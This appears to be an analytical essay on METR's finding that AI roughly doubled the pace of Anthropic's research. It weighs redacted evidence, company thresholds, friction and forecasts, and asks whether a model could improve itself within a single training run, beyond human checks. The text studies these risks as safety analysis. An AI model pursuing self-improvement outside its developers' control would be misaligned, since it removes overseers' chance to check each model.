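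The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report, gives the later rate as 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. The company's technical report on a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

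Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

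That figure may be lower because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because its models were less closely tuned to the tests than theirs. A ratio of growth rates is also sensitive to the earlier rate. If Anthropic's true rate of progress before October 2025 was a third higher than the index shows, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4.

Even a true doubling would be a one-time change of pace, since two straight lines, the second twice as steep as the first, fit a company that sped up once and then held its new pace. For progress to compound, the line has to keep getting steeper. METR thinks this may be happening, but one year of scores isn't enough to tell.

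### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, then on a simple reading AI supplies 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic's pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress would therefore be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the pace has risen only to 1.3, the same calculation gives about 1.2 times.

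METR reached its estimate partly by ruling out other causes. It is confident that the company's training compute didn't start growing faster. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted.

The timing is also consistent with AI speeding up progress, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. But METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, so the timing is weak evidence that AI started the acceleration, though better evidence that AI has sustained it.

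One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company finds promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In this account, Claude helps even without better judgement than the researcher, because it makes ideas so easy to try that the researcher can test ten even if nine fail.

Staff estimates are much larger than METR's. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

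Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's team disagreed about some of it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

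### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's early-warning threshold is reached when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to be monitoring everything that happens within its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Much of the argument relied on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

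METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence since the model's release, including METR's own tests, showed that the model couldn't do the research alone. With only the report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed.

In its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

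In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. thezvi reports that the company's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. Two months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

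Anthropic has since changed its position. 80,000 Hours reports that the latest version of the filing for Anthropic's share offering says the company has crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications.

The change doesn't imply that anything sudden happened between September and November. The estimates were 1.5 or more, 1.7, 1.9 and 1.97, and all lie within METR's range of uncertainty. With measurements this imprecise, a company close to a threshold of 2 can defend for months either the claim that it has crossed the threshold or the claim that it hasn't.

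### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement. The company's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for this ability, High and Critical.

In the April 2025 version of the framework, a model counts as High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. A model can meet this definition by helping people, without choosing a research question or changing anything about itself.

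OpenAI defines Critical as fully automated AI research. A model qualifies if it is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, or if the company makes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a step like the one from its reasoning model o1 to o3, made in about four weeks.

So even the more dangerous level allows four weeks for each generation. A company that reached that level would produce about 13 generations a year, which could transform the field. But neither company has a threshold for many rounds of improvement in one night.

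The two companies' thresholds also differ in that Anthropic's concerns the speed of progress, whatever form the AI's help takes, while OpenAI's High level concerns the help itself. A company could have excellent AI assistants while its models improved no faster than before, for example if its researchers were short of chips for experiments.

### Compute and commercial interest

Anthropic's computing power and its use of AI have grown at the same time. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, describes a quarter in which the company spent billions of dollars on extra chips at short notice. Larger training runs produce better models, so they could explain part of the steeper line.

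METR answers that training compute was also growing before October 2025, and that its growth didn't accelerate. Steady growth in compute raises scores in both periods, so it can't explain why they rose faster in the later one. But compute can grow steadily on average and still jump for a single model. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models, came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and that such a run usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for this, he gets an acceleration of about 1.4 times. This matches METR's figure for all companies by coincidence, since the two calculations correct for different things.

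Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic didn't redact. According to 80,000 Hours, the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. That is a reason to give METR's judgement some weight, but outsiders can't tell how much. An analysis of public data by the economist Karthik Tadepalli provides a partial check. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

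Anthropic also has a financial interest in the answer, because investors who believe that AI is speeding up AI research have a reason to pay more for its shares. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company planned to sell shares at a valuation of up to about $1.02 trillion. It had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

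Yet this interest doesn't explain what the company published. The public version of its August report was more modest than the private one. Crossing the threshold also brings expensive obligations and unwelcome attention from governments. McCandlish says the company arranged METR's work earlier in the year because it expected further acceleration. METR accepts no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models, and it needs their cooperation to continue.

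The commercial interest matters more for how the company describes the future. A measured doubling on well-specified tests only partly supports a plan to close the loop.

### Friction

The essay *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) raises a different objection, that friction offsets much of what AI adds to research. Agents write code faster than people can review it, and many agents repeat one another's work. Experiments have to wait for chips, and people still have to decide which results to believe.

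Anthropic's figures fit this account. They shrink as the measure gets closer to the quality of the model.

| Measure at Anthropic | Period | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity with the best internal model, by staff's own estimate | October 2026, compared with no AI | About 12 times |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Rate of progress on Anthropic's index | Year from October 2025, compared with earlier | 1.9 times |

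Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. The rows also cover different periods and comparisons, so the differences between them don't exactly measure the effect of friction.

A simple calculation shows how a large gain for individuals can become a small one for the company. Suppose AI makes a share p of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The whole then speeds up by

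1 / (1 − p + p/12)

If AI speeds up 55 per cent of the work (p = 0.55), the work as a whole goes about 2 times as fast. Even if AI did that 55 per cent instantly, the overall speedup would rise only to 2.2 times, because the other 45 per cent would take as long as before. A larger speedup would depend on AI taking over more kinds of work, such as judging results and choosing what to study.

Friction slows the compounding but does not necessarily end it. If each new model could double the pace of research but only a quarter of the extra speed survives, the pace rises by 25 per cent per generation. After five generations it has roughly tripled, whereas without losses it would have grown 32-fold. The process levels off only if the losses grow as the models improve. They might, since each round automates the easiest remaining work.

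METR found no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it isn't confident in the finding. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

A model improving itself in mid-training would avoid some of this friction, because it wouldn't wait for meetings or for a colleague to approve its code. But its experiments would take as long as before, it would have far fewer chips to run them on, and nobody would catch a mistake before the next round built on it.

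### Assisted research and a closed loop

People who agree about Anthropic's numbers can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they set different standards for it. Under a weak standard, AI only has to help researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. The Indian Express uses a stronger one, defining recursive self-improvement as a system designing and developing its successor without any human intervention.

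Anthropic meets the weak standard if METR is right, but it doesn't meet the strong one. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. 80,000 Hours notes that Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from end to end early in the year and about a quarter by August, still under supervision.

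The two standards lead to different predictions. While people remain necessary, their working hours and attention limit the speed of the loop, and more AI help with the work that AI can already do brings diminishing returns. Once AI can do everything, more chips mean more AI researchers, and the growth equation with AI labour applies. The transition needn't be abrupt, but in the calculation above, cutting the remaining human share from 45 per cent to 5 per cent would raise the speed-up from about 2 to nearly 8.

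A model alone on a cluster at night is in the position the strong standard describes, with nobody there to supply the judgement it lacks. Evidence that Claude makes a good researcher much faster therefore doesn't show whether Claude could do the research alone. A checkpoint from the middle of a training run would also usually be less able than a finished model.

### Forecasts of an acceleration

Several forecasters changed their views after METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He says he was seriously wrong and that, after the report, he thinks superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris now thinks there is about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year.

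These reactions come from people who already studied the risk and were chosen by an interviewer who trusts them, not from a survey. They still carry some information, because Greenblatt changed his mind after his prediction turned out too low.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated the trend in Claude's share of Anthropic's research. He projected, in a passage thezvi quotes, that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on whether the share keeps rising at the same rate. It rose by about a quarter in half a year, and at that rate it would reach 100% in early 2028. It would take longer if the last tasks are the hardest, as the friction argument suggests.

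The best-known forecast of runaway self-improvement is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its fictional company uses each model to speed up research on the next, and by autumn 2027 AI systems make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. 80,000 Hours points out that the acceleration METR found doesn't arrive in the scenario until early 2027, so reality may be a few months ahead of it.

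*AI 2027* also comes closer than the other forecasts to describing improvement within a training run. In its scenario, an AI model called Agent-2 never really finishes training, because the company updates its weights every day using data that the previous day's version produced. This is within-run improvement, but the company directs the process and provides the chips, and the acceleration takes most of a year.

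Surveys of larger groups are less specific. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents to assess the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Most of those asked gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. The question assumes that AI already does nearly all the research, so the answers don't predict when that will happen. They also predate every model that has measurably sped up a laboratory.

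METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, examines the possibility that AI agents will automate AI research and make progress in months that would take many years at the current rate. It treats this as a capability that developers should monitor because the effects on society and national security could be enormous.

None of these forecasts gives a probability that a model will take off during a single training run. The shortest periods they cover are months, in METR's pilot, and weeks, in *AI 2027*. A forecaster could consistently expect explosive progress in AI research over a year and still see almost no chance of a takeoff overnight.

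### From a faster year to a single night

At twice the pace of research before October 2025, sixteen hours of work produce as much progress as 32 hours did then. Research would have to run at about 550 times that earlier pace to fit a year of the old progress into sixteen hours. *AI 2027* describes a year of progress per week, which is 52 times the earlier pace, and OpenAI's Critical level requires five times that pace.

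A speed-up of 2 would have to double about eight more times to reach 550. 80,000 Hours imagines the speed-up growing until two years of progress take six months, then three months, then six weeks. If it doubled every year, it would reach 550 in about 2034, and if it doubled every month, in the summer of 2027. METR's data aren't enough to distinguish between such futures. Either way, there would be many successive models before a one-night takeoff became possible at the measured trend, and each would give people a chance to notice.

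The measured speed-up also occurred under conditions that the scenario leaves out. Anthropic's researchers choose the questions, give Claude permission to work on the training code, and assign it chips. The gains appear in a new model at the end of a new run. METR's result is therefore evidence for the scenario's fifth assumption, that each gain can bring the next one sooner, but the other four assumptions didn't have to hold for the speed-up to occur.

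Even so, the result weakens some reasons for doubt. If Claude supplies much of the extra progress at Anthropic, models can evidently help improve large networks under real conditions, not only in small experiments. That makes it harder to argue that a model in training wouldn't know what to change. 80,000 Hours adds that researchers see early signs of Claude working autonomously in several parts of the training process.

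The interval between generations also seems to be shrinking. Anthropic finished three internal models in about four months. Some of their training may have overlapped, and they may have shared a base model, so the dates don't show how long one full cycle takes. But if companies keep shortening the cycle, or let a model's training continue indefinitely as in *AI 2027*, the two loops will become harder to distinguish. Shorter cycles also leave less time to check each model before it begins work on the next.

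In one respect, a fast loop between generations makes a takeoff within a single training run less likely. A half-trained model could improve overnight only if large, easy improvements were still undiscovered. A company whose finished models search for improvements all day, with permission and far more chips, will already have found many of them. Those models will also be using chips that would otherwise be idle. To outdo them, the half-trained model would have to find something they had all missed and test it on whatever computing power they left unused.
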